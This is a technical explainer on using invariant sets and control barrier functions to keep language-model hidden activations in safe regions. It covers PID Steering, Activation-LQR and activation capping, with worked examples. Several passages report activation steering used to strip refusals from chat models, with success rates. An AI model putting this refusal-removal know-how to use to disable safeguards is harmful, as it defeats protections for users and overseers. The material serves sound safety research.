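# Invariant-set guarantees for constraining hidden activations in neural networks

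## Hidden activations, invariant sets and barrier functions

An invariant set is a region of states that a system never leaves once it starts inside. Control engineers use such sets to prove that a car keeps its distance from the car ahead, or that a walking robot always lands its foot on a stepping stone. They only have to check which way the system moves at the edge of the region, so they do not need to simulate every possible trajectory.

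Since 2024, researchers have applied this mathematics to neural networks, mostly language models. The state that moves is a list of several thousand numbers inside the network, the region is a set of such lists associated with acceptable behaviour, and the control is an edit to the numbers while the network runs. Safety tests measure how often a language model fails, but any new prompt could still cause a failure. An invariance proof, if it applied, would rule out a whole class of failures for every prompt. Whether it applies depends on the theorem's assumptions and on what moves inside the network.

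### What moves inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, turns each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of d numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to, and that does no processing of its own. The dimension d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and the stack can have many layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). The value of the stream at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or hidden activation, h.

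Each layer makes two additions, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. The attention block comes first. For a given position it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors, and adds the sum to the stream. This is how information passes from one token to another. The feed-forward block then treats each position by itself: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome. With both additions lumped into one function F_ℓ for layer ℓ, the update takes the form used in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026):

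h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

The formula is slightly simplified. Attention draws on earlier positions, so F_ℓ also depends on their hidden states, and an exact equation has to include all positions. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the single vector h with a matrix that has d rows and one column per token.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks the next token, usually by a random draw. The model appends that token to the text and runs the longer text through all the layers again. Within one pass, the hidden state moves from layer to layer, and this motion is deterministic given the text. At a fixed layer, the hidden state also moves from token to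 token as the answer grows, and the random draw affects every step.

Neither motion is continuous, but most of the theory below concerns differential equations. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain the usual way to relate discrete steps to differential equations. Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a differential equation numerically, repeatedly adds a small multiple of the current velocity to the current state, and a residual layer does the same kind of addition. Under suitable conditions, a network with enough layers and small enough steps stays within any chosen tolerance of the differential equation's solution. However, a trained transformer has a fixed number of layers, and ordinary training does not force its steps to be small.

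Researchers can change h at some layer and let the remaining layers compute from the new value. This is usually called activation steering, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it as leaving the model's weights unchanged. The simplest edit, and the basic setting in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), replaces h with h + c·v, where v is a fixed direction and c sets the strength. One common way to find v is to run the model on two contrasting groups of examples, average the hidden states in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Other edits depend on the current state. For example, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduced activation capping, which raises the component of h along one direction up to a set minimum whenever it falls below it. In control theory, the edit is the control input, u.

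Because layers only add to the stream, a vector added by an edit stays in the sum until a later layer writes its negative, and later tokens can pick it up through attention. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads clear out what earlier layers have stored in the stream. Putting h where it should be at layer 20 therefore doesn't determine where it will be at layer 25.

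### Sets that a system never leaves

Suppose the state h evolves without control input according to dh/dt = f(h). A set C is forward-invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C for as long as the trajectory exists. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) relate invariance to Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction in computer science between safety (bad things do not happen) and liveness (good things eventually do). Invariance is purely a safety property, so a hidden state that stays forever at one harmless point satisfies it, even though the model would be useless.

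The basic theorem is from 1942. Mitio Nagumo, a mathematician at the Imperial University of Osaka, published it in German, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, put it into English. Its modern form describes the set by a function. Let b be a smooth function of the state and let C consist of all h with b(h) ≥ 0, so that the boundary is where b(h) = 0. Then C is forward-invariant exactly when

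db/dt = ∇b(h)·f(h) ≥ 0 at every boundary point.

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest, which at the boundary is straight into the set. The inequality therefore means that the velocity at the boundary points inward or along the boundary. It only needs to be checked there, because a continuous trajectory cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary.

The guarantee also requires that ∇b not vanish on the boundary. For example, the set x ≤ 1 on a line can be described by b(x) = (1−x)³. If a point moves right at constant speed 1, then db/dt = −3(1−x)², which is zero at x = 1, so the inequality holds there but the point still crosses the boundary. The choice b(x) = 1−x describes the same set and gives db/dt = −1, which correctly violates the inequality.

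The velocity must also not change too abruptly with the state. With the same set x ≤ 1, let dx/dt = 2√|x−1| and start at x = 1. The velocity there is zero, so it does not point outward. One solution stays at 1 forever, but x(t) = 1 + t² solves the same equation from the same start and leaves the set immediately. Nagumo's first theorem gives a condition under which at least one solution remains in the set. To show that all solutions do, his sixth theorem adds a Lipschitz condition, which requires that the velocity at a point outside the set differ from the velocity at the nearest point of the set by at most a constant times the distance between the two points.

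### Barrier functions and the term α·b(h)

Mathematicians, including Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis around 1970, rediscovered Nagumo's result several times. It reappeared in 2004, when Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie used barrier certificates to verify hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches. A barrier certificate is a function that has one sign on all permitted starting states and the other on all unsafe states, and its value never moves toward the unsafe sign along any trajectory. Finding such a function proves, without solving the equations of motion, that no permitted starting state leads to an unsafe one.

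In terms of b, the certificate's requirement is db/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in C, and that is far more than safety needs. It makes every level of b a one-way gate: a state that has reached b = 5 may never go back to b = 4, although both are safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, replaced it with a condition that tightens only as the edge comes near:

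db/dt ≥ −α·b(h), with α > 0.

Deep inside the set, b is large, the right-hand side is very negative, and the state may move toward the boundary quickly. The permitted speed falls as b shrinks, and at b = 0 the condition reduces to Nagumo's. The constant α is a rate. When it is larger, the state can slow down later but must then do so more sharply. Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of b that is zero at zero (an extended class-K function) in place of α·b. Current work often uses the linear version. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) does too, but notes that its results need only forward invariance and also hold for the other choices.

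With the linear version the proof takes three lines of calculus. Write b(t) for the value of b along a trajectory and consider the product e^(αt)·b(t). Its derivative is e^(αt)·(db/dt + α·b), which the condition makes non-negative. The product therefore never falls below its starting value b(0), and dividing by e^(αt) gives

b(t) ≥ b(0)·e^(−αt).

If b(0) ≥ 0, the right-hand side is never negative, so b(t) is never negative either. The state may keep approaching the boundary indefinitely, but it does not cross it.

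This argument compares the real motion with the simplest equation that could describe it, db/dt = −α·b, and shows that the real motion does no worse. The last part of Nagumo's paper already compares a system of many equations with a single one in this way. The argument is appealing for hidden activations because it concerns only the number b(t), so it works identically whether h has two entries or ten thousand. Any difficulty from high dimension comes from f, b, and the requirement that the inequality hold at every state.

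The same bound is useful when b(0) is negative. It then rises toward zero, so a state that starts outside C, or that a disturbance has pushed out, moves back toward the set, provided the condition also holds outside C. Ames and colleagues stress this practical benefit in their 2019 survey, since noise and modelling errors do push real machines out of the safe set. The bound reaches zero only in the limit, so it does not give a time by which the state will be safe again.

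Every closed and bounded invariant set has a barrier function of this kind, under the mild conditions in the 2016 paper and with a suitable increasing function in place of α·b. This can fail for unbounded sets. Ames and colleagues give an example in the plane, with dx₁/dt = −x₂/2 and dx₂/dt = 1 − x₁³. The region above the parabola x₂ = x₁² is invariant, because b = x₂ − x₁² increases at rate 1 everywhere on the edge. Just inside the edge, where b equals a small positive r, the rate is r·x₁ + 1, which has no lower bound as x₁ goes to −∞. No function of b alone can therefore bound the rate from below. The simplest safe sets in activation space are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. These are also unbounded, so failing to find a barrier function for one does not show that the activations leave it.

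### The safety filter

So far the system has run by itself. With a control input the equation becomes dh/dt = f(h) + g(h)·u, where f is the drift that would occur without intervention and g describes how the control acts on the state. The question then changes from whether the set is invariant to whether someone can make it so. Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer proposed a first control barrier function in 2007, with the strict requirement that some control keep b from falling at all. The version now in general use carries the relaxed condition. A function b is a control barrier function (CBF) if at every state some allowed u achieves

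∇b(h)·(f(h) + g(h)·u) ≥ −α·b(h).

Control theorists usually write x for the state and h for the barrier function. Work on language models uses h for the hidden state, so *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses b for its barrier, which is a learned safety classifier.

Usually many controls satisfy the inequality, and the designer has a planned control that serves the actual task. A safety filter picks the allowed control closest to the plan:

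minimise ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to ∇b(h)·(f(h) + g(h)·u) ≥ −α·b(h).

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under a constraint that is linear in u. If the planned update already satisfies the constraint, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the constraint. The source of the planned update does not matter, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) says of safety filters in general. This is a good part of their appeal for neural networks, because the filter can take whatever update the network would have made without anyone needing to understand why the network would have made it.

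With a single constraint and no limit on the size of u, the program even has an explicit solution. In the simplest setting, where the control moves the state directly (dh/dt = u), it reads

u = u_plan + λ·∇b(h), with λ = max(0, −(∇b(h)·u_plan + α·b(h)) / ‖∇b(h)‖²).

The correction runs along the gradient of b and is just long enough to satisfy the barrier condition. In thousands of dimensions, computing it requires the gradient and two inner products.

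An example on a line shows all the parts at work. The state is a number x with dx/dt = u, the safe set is x ≤ 1, and the plan is to move right at speed 2 without stopping. Take b(x) = 1 − x and α = 1. Then db/dt = −u, so the condition −u ≥ −(1 − x) becomes

u ≤ 1 − x.

At x = −3 the limit is 4 and the plan of 2 goes through unchanged. The filter first bites at x = −1, where the limit is exactly 2. At x = 0.5 it allows u = 0.5, a quarter of the planned speed. From there on the state obeys dx/dt = 1 − x, with the solution

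x(t) = 1 − 0.5·e^(−t).

After one unit of time x is about 0.82, after three it is about 0.98, and it approaches 1 without ever crossing. Without the filter, x would have crossed 1 after a quarter of a unit. The value of the barrier is b(t) = 0.5·e^(−t), which is exactly the lower bound from the comparison argument, because the filter changes the plan only as much as the inequality requires. If x starts at 1.5, outside the set, the limit there is −0.5, so the filter reverses the motion and brings the state back toward the set.

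Changing α changes how the state approaches the boundary but does not affect the guarantee. With α = 4, the limit is 4(1 − x), and the plan runs at full speed until x = 0.5. As α grows without bound, the rule approaches one that does nothing until x = 1 and then instantly drops the speed from 2 to 0. Nagumo's boundary condition alone would permit this, but controls that jump at the boundary tend to chatter, switching rapidly back and forth across it. The theorem of Ames and colleagues therefore requires the control to be Lipschitz continuous in the state.

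The example on the line is easy because u changes x directly and can be arbitrarily large. A driver ten metres from a wall can only brake, which affects the car's position only through its speed. If b is the distance to the wall, u does not appear in db/dt, and from a high enough speed no permitted braking prevents the collision even though b is still positive. The states from which some allowed control can keep the system safe forever make up the largest controlled-invariant set within the safe region, and this set may be much smaller than the region the designer had in mind. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) observes that a valid barrier can certify at most this set.

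All of this also assumes that f and g are correct. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies which guarantees still hold when the real velocity differs from the model's. The method tolerates some error of this kind because it pulls the state back toward C from outside. Random disturbances of unbounded size are harder to handle. For these, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) bounds the probability that the state leaves the set, rather than guaranteeing that it never does. Since a language model ordinarily samples its tokens at random, anyone who wants to guarantee that the state never leaves the set from one token to the next has to explain what effects the randomness can and cannot have.

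### The condition for systems that move in steps

Layers and tokens come one at a time, so the version of the condition that fits a network most directly is the discrete one. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried control barrier functions over to discrete time for walking robots. In the form that Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, use, each step must satisfy

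b(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·b(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The barrier may lose at most a fraction γ of its value in each step. After k steps, b is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, so, again, a system that starts safe stays safe. At γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. Smaller values constrain the system earlier and make it approach the boundary more gently. But Zeng and colleagues point out that if γ is too small, there may be no control that satisfies the condition, in which case the optimisation has no solution.

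On the line, suppose the filter sets u = 1 − x and holds it for half a unit of time at each step. From 0.5 the state moves to 0.75, then to 0.875, and b halves at every step, so γ = 0.5. For this rule, γ always equals α times the step length. If the filter holds u for three units instead, the state moves from 0.5 to 2, well outside the set, even though u satisfied the continuous-time condition at the start of the step.

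Discrete time can also make the filter harder to compute. The constraint now involves b at the next state, which depends on u. If b is linear and the next state depends linearly on u, the filter is still a quadratic program, and this covers safe sets with flat sides. With a curved barrier, it generally becomes a non-linear program, as Agrawal and Sreenath found. Such programs are slower to solve and may have solutions that are only locally optimal. This makes it tempting to use the more convenient continuous-time formula even though the system moves in discrete steps.

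### Five premises

Every invariance proof, for a robot or for a language model, rests on five premises.

1. The equation of motion in the proof is the one that the system really follows. Otherwise the theorem is true of a system that nobody is running.
2. The state starts inside the safe set. In a language model the user's prompt has a large say in where that start is.
3. At every state in the set, some control that the designer is actually able to apply satisfies the barrier condition.
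4. The chosen control meets the condition at every state that the system can reach, and the state stays in the set through the whole of each step. Checking a sample of states, however large, does not establish this.
5. The set means what its designer intends. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* puts it in terms of constraints: safety follows when the invariant set lies within them, and for a language model the constraint that people care about concerns the text, while the set consists of vectors.

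## Choosing the state and the time step

Whether a set is invariant depends on how the state moves. A language model's hidden states change from layer to layer, from token to token, and from turn to turn in a conversation. An editing method can add another kind of motion by moving one hidden vector in small steps while the network's own computation is paused. A proof about one of these motions doesn't cover the others, so a designer has to choose the time step before the safe set.

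| Time step | What moves | What enters from outside | What an invariance proof would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | The hidden states of the text so far, during one run through the layers | Nothing, once the text is fixed | The hidden states stay in their safe sets all the way to the next-token scores |
| One token | The text so far, and the hidden states that follow from it | The random draw of each token | Every hidden state in the answer stays in the set, whichever tokens come up |
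| One turn | The conversation after each reply | Each new user message | No sequence of user messages takes the conversation out of the set |
| One small step of an edit | A single hidden vector at a fixed layer and token | Nothing | The vector is in the set when the network resumes |

Activations are easiest to model when each layer is one time step, because their motion is then deterministic for a given text and ends after a few dozen steps. But the typical size of the activations differs between layers, so the safe set has to change too. A proof needs a set C_k for each layer k and has to show that layer k, together with the edit, maps every point of C_k into C_(k+1). Some theorists replace the layers with a differential equation and treat depth as continuous time.

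### Layers as time: PID Steering

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, start from two groups of prompts, one with a wanted property and one without it, such as harmless and toxic text. At each layer k the difference between the two average hidden states, wanted minus unwanted, is the error e(k) that steering should remove. If an editor adds a vector u(k) to the hidden states of the unwanted group, the error at the next layer is

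e(k+1) = A(k)·(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k).

Here A(k) is the layer's average Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in the layer's input affect its output. The disturbance w(k) is everything not captured by A(k), namely the differences between prompts and the layer's curvature.

Common steering methods add a multiple of the error, u = p·e, which engineers call proportional control. The error then follows e(k+1) = (1−p)·A(k)·e(k) + w(k). Let M be the largest factor by which any A(k) stretches a vector, let W be the largest size of w(k), and set q = M·|1−p|. If q < 1, Nguyen and colleagues show that

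‖e(k)‖ ≤ q^k·‖e(0)‖ + W/(1−q).

The initial error dies out, but an error caused by w remains. The inequality shows stability and also gives an invariant set. If the error is at most W/(1−q) at one layer, then at the next it is at most q·W/(1−q) + W = W/(1−q), so errors inside the ball of that radius stay inside it. When p = 1, q is zero for any M. The edit then moves the average of the unwanted group exactly onto the average of the wanted group, and only w remains after one layer.

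PID Steering adds two terms to the proportional one:

u(k) = K_p·e(k) + K_i·(e(0) + … + e(k−1)) + K_d·(e(k) − e(k−1)).

The integral term, with gain K_i, sums the errors of all earlier layers and keeps correcting as long as an error persists. The derivative term, with gain K_d, responds to the latest change in the error and damps overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues tried the three versions on a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Proportional control left a constant error. Adding the integral term removed it after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller.

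The stability theorem for the integral term is wrong as printed. It requires q + M·K_i < 1, and its proof bounds the sizes of the error and the accumulated sum using a two-by-two matrix with rows (q, M·K_i) and (1, 1). The determinant of this matrix is q − M·K_i, but the proof uses q + M·K_i. With the correct sign, the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1 for every positive K_i, so the bound grows from layer to layer.

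The claim itself can also fail, even in one dimension. Suppose that every layer multiplies by −1, that K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.5, and that there is no disturbance. The condition holds, since q + M·K_i = 0.5, but an initial error of 1 becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.375 and keeps growing. The condition does suffice if every layer multiplies by the same positive number. Residual layers add to the stream, so they mostly preserve a vector's direction, which may be why the method works in practice. But the theorem needs an assumption about how layers change direction, and the theorem for the full PID controller has the same problem because it starts from a stable integral loop.

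High dimension affects the guarantee through M, which depends on the most amplified direction among thousands. With K_p = 1, Nguyen and colleagues put the limit on K_i at 0.23 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.1355 for Gemma-2-2B. Their condition then implies that M is about 4.3 for the larger model and 7.4 for the smaller one. Plain proportional steering on the smaller model would have a guarantee only for p between about 0.86 and 1.14.

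The treatment of w is also circular. The stability proof assumes that w is bounded, but the appendix uses the loop's stability to justify the claim that the part of w due to curvature stays bounded. For the two statements to support each other, someone would have to show that the curvature is small enough at the error sizes that actually occur.

In experiments, the controller still reduced toxicity. On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, it cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama-3-8B. The same steering framework without the integral and derivative terms reached 0.68% and 1.21%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than two points. Nguyen and colleagues also used the controller to steer chat models away from refusal, and this attack succeeded 92.65% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B.

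None of this mathematics bounds the error for a single prompt. Errors of 10 and −10 on two prompts average to zero and so satisfy the theorem, but a user sends one prompt at a time. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, add that PID Steering computes its signals in advance. The method is therefore effectively open-loop when the model runs, meaning it does not react to the current hidden state.

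### A linear model of each layer

Their own method, Activation-LQR, does react. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a classical method for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control. The layer equation is

h_(k+1) = φ_k(h_k) + u_k,

where φ_k is the whole transformer block and h_k is the hidden state at the last token position. At each layer, Skifstad and colleagues compute a unit vector v_k from the difference between two group averages, and they set a target for the component v_k·h_k. The target is λ times the distance between the averages, where λ is a strength that the user chooses. They then replace φ_k with its Jacobian A_k at the average hidden state of the wanted group.

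For the linear model, they choose the edits that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared edit sizes over all layers. The solution runs backward from the last layer to the first and produces a matrix K_k for each layer, so the edit at layer 5 already allows for what layers 6, 7 and 8 will do to it. When the model runs, the edit is

u_k = (target_k − v_k·h_k)·K_k·v_k.

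Its direction is fixed in advance, and its size depends on how far the current hidden state is from the target.

Computing new Jacobians for every prompt would be too slow, so the method reuses the same K_k for all prompts. This is reasonable only if a layer's Jacobians are similar at different hidden states. To test this, Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored pairs of them from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For related prompts, it was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle ones.

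These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare only the few directions in which each Jacobian's output is largest and ignore which inputs lead to those outputs. Two matrices could score a perfect 1 even if one sends a given input to a large output and the other sends the same input to zero. A more direct test compares the linear prediction with the network's actual activation. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) did this for Cosmos-Policy 2B, a robot-control model, in a 64-dimensional subspace of its activations and under changes of camera angle. It found that a first-order approximation captures the dynamics well there. Both results describe typical states, whereas an invariance proof needs a bound that holds at every state in the set.

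Skifstad and colleagues do derive a bound. Let δ_k be the deviation of the hidden state from a reference path through the layers. Then

‖δ_k‖ ≤ ‖Φ_(k,1)‖·‖δ_1‖ + Σ_(i<k) ‖Φ_(k,i+1)‖·(‖ε_i‖ + ½·L_i·‖δ_i‖²).

Φ_(k,i) is the product of the controlled layer matrices from layer i to layer k−1, which measures how much of a deviation at layer i remains at layer k. The reference path consists of averages that the network would not produce in sequence, and ε_i is the resulting mismatch. L_i bounds the curvature of layer i. If the right-hand side never exceeds some r, and the reference path stays inside the safe set at a distance of at least r from its boundary, then the hidden state stays in the set at every layer, so a tracking bound can replace an invariance proof.

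The theorem assumes that each block is twice continuously differentiable and that L_i is valid throughout the region the deviations reach. It also assumes that the controller responds to the whole deviation, u_k = −K_k·δ_k, so that the matrix A_k − K_k governs the next step. Activation-LQR's edit responds only to the deviation's component along v_k. Even if the target lies on the reference path, the matrix is then A_k − K_k·v_k·v_kᵀ, and the edit does not correct deviations perpendicular to v_k. The same algebra would give a bound for this controller, but with different matrices, which may shrink deviations much less.

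Nobody knows the true L_i either. Skifstad and colleagues estimated it as the largest value in a sample of runs, and the measured error stayed below the resulting bound at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. The linearisation errors grew and the bound became looser on jailbreak and Japanese prompts, although tracking remained stable. A sampled maximum can be too low for some prompt outside the sample, and an attacker has an incentive to look for such a prompt.

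Activation-LQR reduced toxic outputs from 4.16% to 0.18% on Gemma-2-2B, from 5.14% to 0.12% on Llama-3-8B, and from 3.26% to 0.12% on Qwen-2.5-14B. In the same test, PID Steering reduced them to 0.86% on Gemma and 0.70% on Llama, but did not reduce them on Qwen, where the rate was 3.52%. On Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the comparison, Activation-LQR reduced toxic outputs from 5.64% to 1.12%. The side effects of steering vary considerably by task. Steering Qwen-2.5-32B toward truthful answers raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 55 to 85, but lowered MMLU from 83 to 75.

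### Tokens as time, and the missing part of the state

In the invariance theorems, a state contains everything that determines the next step apart from the inputs. A single hidden vector doesn't contain enough to be a state, because attention also uses the vectors at earlier positions. As a toy version of attention, let the next number be the average of the current number and one earlier number, and let the safe set be x ≤ 1. Suppose the current number is 0.9. If the earlier number was 0.5, the next number is 0.7, which is safe. If the earlier number was 3, the next number is 1.95, which is unsafe. The current number is the same in both cases, so no condition on it alone can distinguish them.

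Within one run through the layers, the state can be limited to the last position. No position draws on later ones, so the hidden states at earlier positions are fixed for a given text and act as coefficients in the equation for the last position. Skifstad and colleagues edit only that position, which keeps their state at d numbers. The equation then changes with every prompt, which is one more reason their method depends on the Jacobians being similar.

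The workaround fails when the time step is one token, because the last position becomes one of the earlier ones at the next step. The complete state is then the whole text so far, plus any edits that a fixed rule does not determine. *BarrierSteer* (2026) defines the state as the user's query plus all tokens up to step t and computes the hidden vector from it, so the vector is, in control terms, a measurement of the state. But the method treats the vector as the state when it applies the barrier condition, and it writes the condition with a time derivative, which has no literal meaning between one token and the next.

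If the state is instead the matrix of all the hidden states, which Rodríguez Abella and colleagues use, it grows by one column with every token. With d = 4,000 and a text of 1,000 tokens, the matrix at one layer has four million entries, and each new token adds 4,000 more. The theorems of Nagumo and his successors apply to spaces of fixed dimension, so a designer would need a separate set for each length of text.

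The next state also depends on which token is sampled. If the model samples from the full softmax distribution, every token in the vocabulary has some chance of coming next, so a guarantee that the state never leaves the set has to cover all of them. Two common decoding rules reduce the number of tokens to cover. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling allows the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 50, a proof has to cover 50 successors of each state. Because invariance is a one-step condition, the proof doesn't have to cover the roughly 10^17 possible continuations of ten tokens. But the condition has to hold at every state in the set, and the allowed tokens change with the state.

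User text is a harder kind of input because no decoding rule limits it and its author may be hostile. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Stefano Soatto and others that, under idealised assumptions, a language model can reach any state in a space of meanings, though perhaps with negligible probability. An attacker who chooses the prompt may be able to raise that probability. A safe region of meanings is therefore unlikely to be invariant without some intervention.

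When the time step is a whole turn, the user's message is the main influence on the system. *The Assistant Axis* found, for instance, that the latest message predicts the model's position on its axis. Other researchers have trained a barrier function on dialogue states. Control theory treats the user's message as a disturbance, and a proof has to assume some limit on it. Yifan Luo and colleagues, whose 2023 work Nguyen and colleagues summarise, instead treat each prompt in a series as the control input and look for the prompts that best accomplish a task. Their framework has no stability guarantee.

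### What changes when the editor can overwrite the state

In robotics, invariance is hard to guarantee mainly because motors have limited power. The driver in front of the wall can brake, but cannot set the car's position and speed directly to safe values. An activation editor can set the hidden state directly. In the layer equation h_(k+1) = φ_k(h_k) + u_k, the edit u_k is a vector of the same length as the hidden state, so for any point c, choosing u_k = c − φ_k(h_k) sets h_(k+1) to c. Every non-empty set is therefore controlled-invariant at the edited layer.

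The barrier condition is also easy to satisfy in the continuous version. The network contributes no drift during an edit, so the dynamics are dh/dt = u. At any safe state, u = 0 satisfies the condition because the right-hand side, −α·b(h), is zero or negative. Outside the set, a large enough push along the gradient of b satisfies it wherever that gradient is not zero. The editor needs no model of the layers, since it measures the hidden state after the network has computed it. If the numerical steps are accurate, the edited vector ends up in the set regardless of the prompt, attack, random draw or number of dimensions.

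This part of the control-theoretic guarantee carries over completely to activation spaces, but it is of little use by itself. An editor could satisfy it by writing the same harmless vector into the last layer at every token, and the model would then produce the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked.

Editors avoid this by keeping their edits small, since large edits can make the text incoherent. Skifstad and colleagues ran a simpler controller on Llama-3.2-1B with highly toxic prompts, for which 44% of unsteered outputs were toxic. Raising the target strength from 1.5 to 2 lowered the toxic share from 1.0% to 0.3%, but the text was incoherent, and distinct words made up only 5% of the output, compared with 24% without steering. Capping the size of u to prevent this brings back the robot's problem. If a layer carries the state a distance of 3 outside the set and the largest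 permitted edit is 2, no permitted edit keeps it inside.

An edit of any size controls only the vector it changes, and the next layer may undo the correction. Activation-LQR addresses this at the last position by editing at every layer, but later layers still use activations from earlier positions, which are unedited.

Skifstad and colleagues used Activation-LQR to remove refusals from Gemma-2-9B, which refused all 104 harmful test prompts when unsteered. Steering at the last token position cut refusals to zero, but only 14% of the answers were harmful. The rest neither refused nor did what the prompt asked. Applying the same rule at every token position raised the harmful share to 77%. They suspect that not refusing and complying are related but not interchangeable in the last position's hidden state. A defender who keeps the state on the refusing side of a refusal direction faces the same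 problem, since the direction may track whether the model refuses rather than whether its answer does harm.

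## Clamping activations to a half-space or a box

The simplest constraint on a hidden state h limits it along one direction. The designer picks a vector v and a threshold τ, and requires the inner product ⟨h,v⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries, to be at least τ. The safe set is then the half-space C = {h : ⟨h,v⟩ ≥ τ}, with the barrier function b(h) = ⟨h,v⟩ − τ. Keeping an edited state in this set takes a few lines of algebra in any dimension. Most of the difficulty is in choosing v and τ so that the set is meaningful, which requires data.

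### Capping as projection

Activation capping replaces h with

h′ = h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v has length 1. If the component of h along v is already at least τ, the minimum is zero and h passes through unchanged. Otherwise the minimum is negative, and the rule adds τ − ⟨h,v⟩ copies of v. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checks the outcome by taking the inner product of the new state with v:

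⟨h′,v⟩ = ⟨h,v⟩ + (τ − ⟨h,v⟩)·⟨v,v⟩ = τ,

because ⟨v,v⟩ = 1. The new state therefore lies exactly on the boundary.

Capping makes the shortest edit that moves h into the half-space. Any edit u that does so must satisfy ⟨u,v⟩ ≥ τ − ⟨h,v⟩, and because v is a unit vector, ⟨u,v⟩ is at most the length of u. So capping is the projection of h onto the half-space. It is also the discrete-time safety filter for this set, with γ = 1 and the layer's own output as the plan.

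Take h = (1, −0.5, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and τ = 1. The component of h along v is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is 0.8 short of the threshold. The rule adds 0.8·v = (0.48, 0.64, 0) and gives

h′ = (1.48, 0.14, 2).

As a check, 0.6·1.48 + 0.8·0.14 = 1. The third coordinate stays the same because v has no component there.

If v had length 2 instead of 1, the same formula would raise the component by four times the shortfall. The difference between two average hidden states rarely has length 1, so a designer who uses this difference as v has to divide it by its length first.

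The algebra holds for every h, so the constraint holds at the capped layer and position for every input. If the rule is applied at all token positions, every column of the hidden-state matrix satisfies the constraint, however long the text is.

The proof does not extend to the next layer. If that layer adds (−1, 0, 0) to the capped state, the result is (0.48, 0.14, 2), whose component along v is only 0.4. A second cap can repair this, but the layer after that can undo the repair, and so on up to the last capped layer. The constraint also places no limit on the state's components perpendicular to v. In the example, the third coordinate could be 2,000 instead of 2 and the state would count as equally safe.

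### Two constraints at once

If we also require the first coordinate to be at most 1, the capped state (1.48, 0.14, 2) violates the new constraint. Clamping that coordinate to 1 gives (1, 0.14, 2), but this lowers the component along v to 0.6 + 0.112 = 0.712, which violates the first constraint. Reversing the order also fails. The original h already satisfies the new constraint, so the clamp leaves it unchanged, and the cap then raises the first coordinate to 1.48.

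Joint projection looks for the nearest point that satisfies both constraints. With the first coordinate at 1, the second must be large enough that 0.6 + 0.8·h₂ ≥ 1, which means at least 0.5. The answer is

(1, 0.5, 2).

The edit has length 1, compared with 0.8 for the cap alone. Alternating the two clamps converges to the same point. Each round reduces the shortfall along v to 0.36 times its previous value (0.288, then 0.104, then 0.037), so a few rounds come close, but no finite number reaches the point exactly. In general, alternating clamps of this kind converge to a point that satisfies all the constraints, if one exists, though it may not be the nearest such point.

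The factor 0.36 is the square of 0.6, the inner product of v with the first coordinate axis. If two constrained directions are perpendicular, their inner product is zero, and clamping along one and then the other gives the exact joint projection in a single pass. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical inner product of about 0.016. But designers choose directions for related behaviours in the same network, and these can overlap substantially.

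### A range for every coordinate

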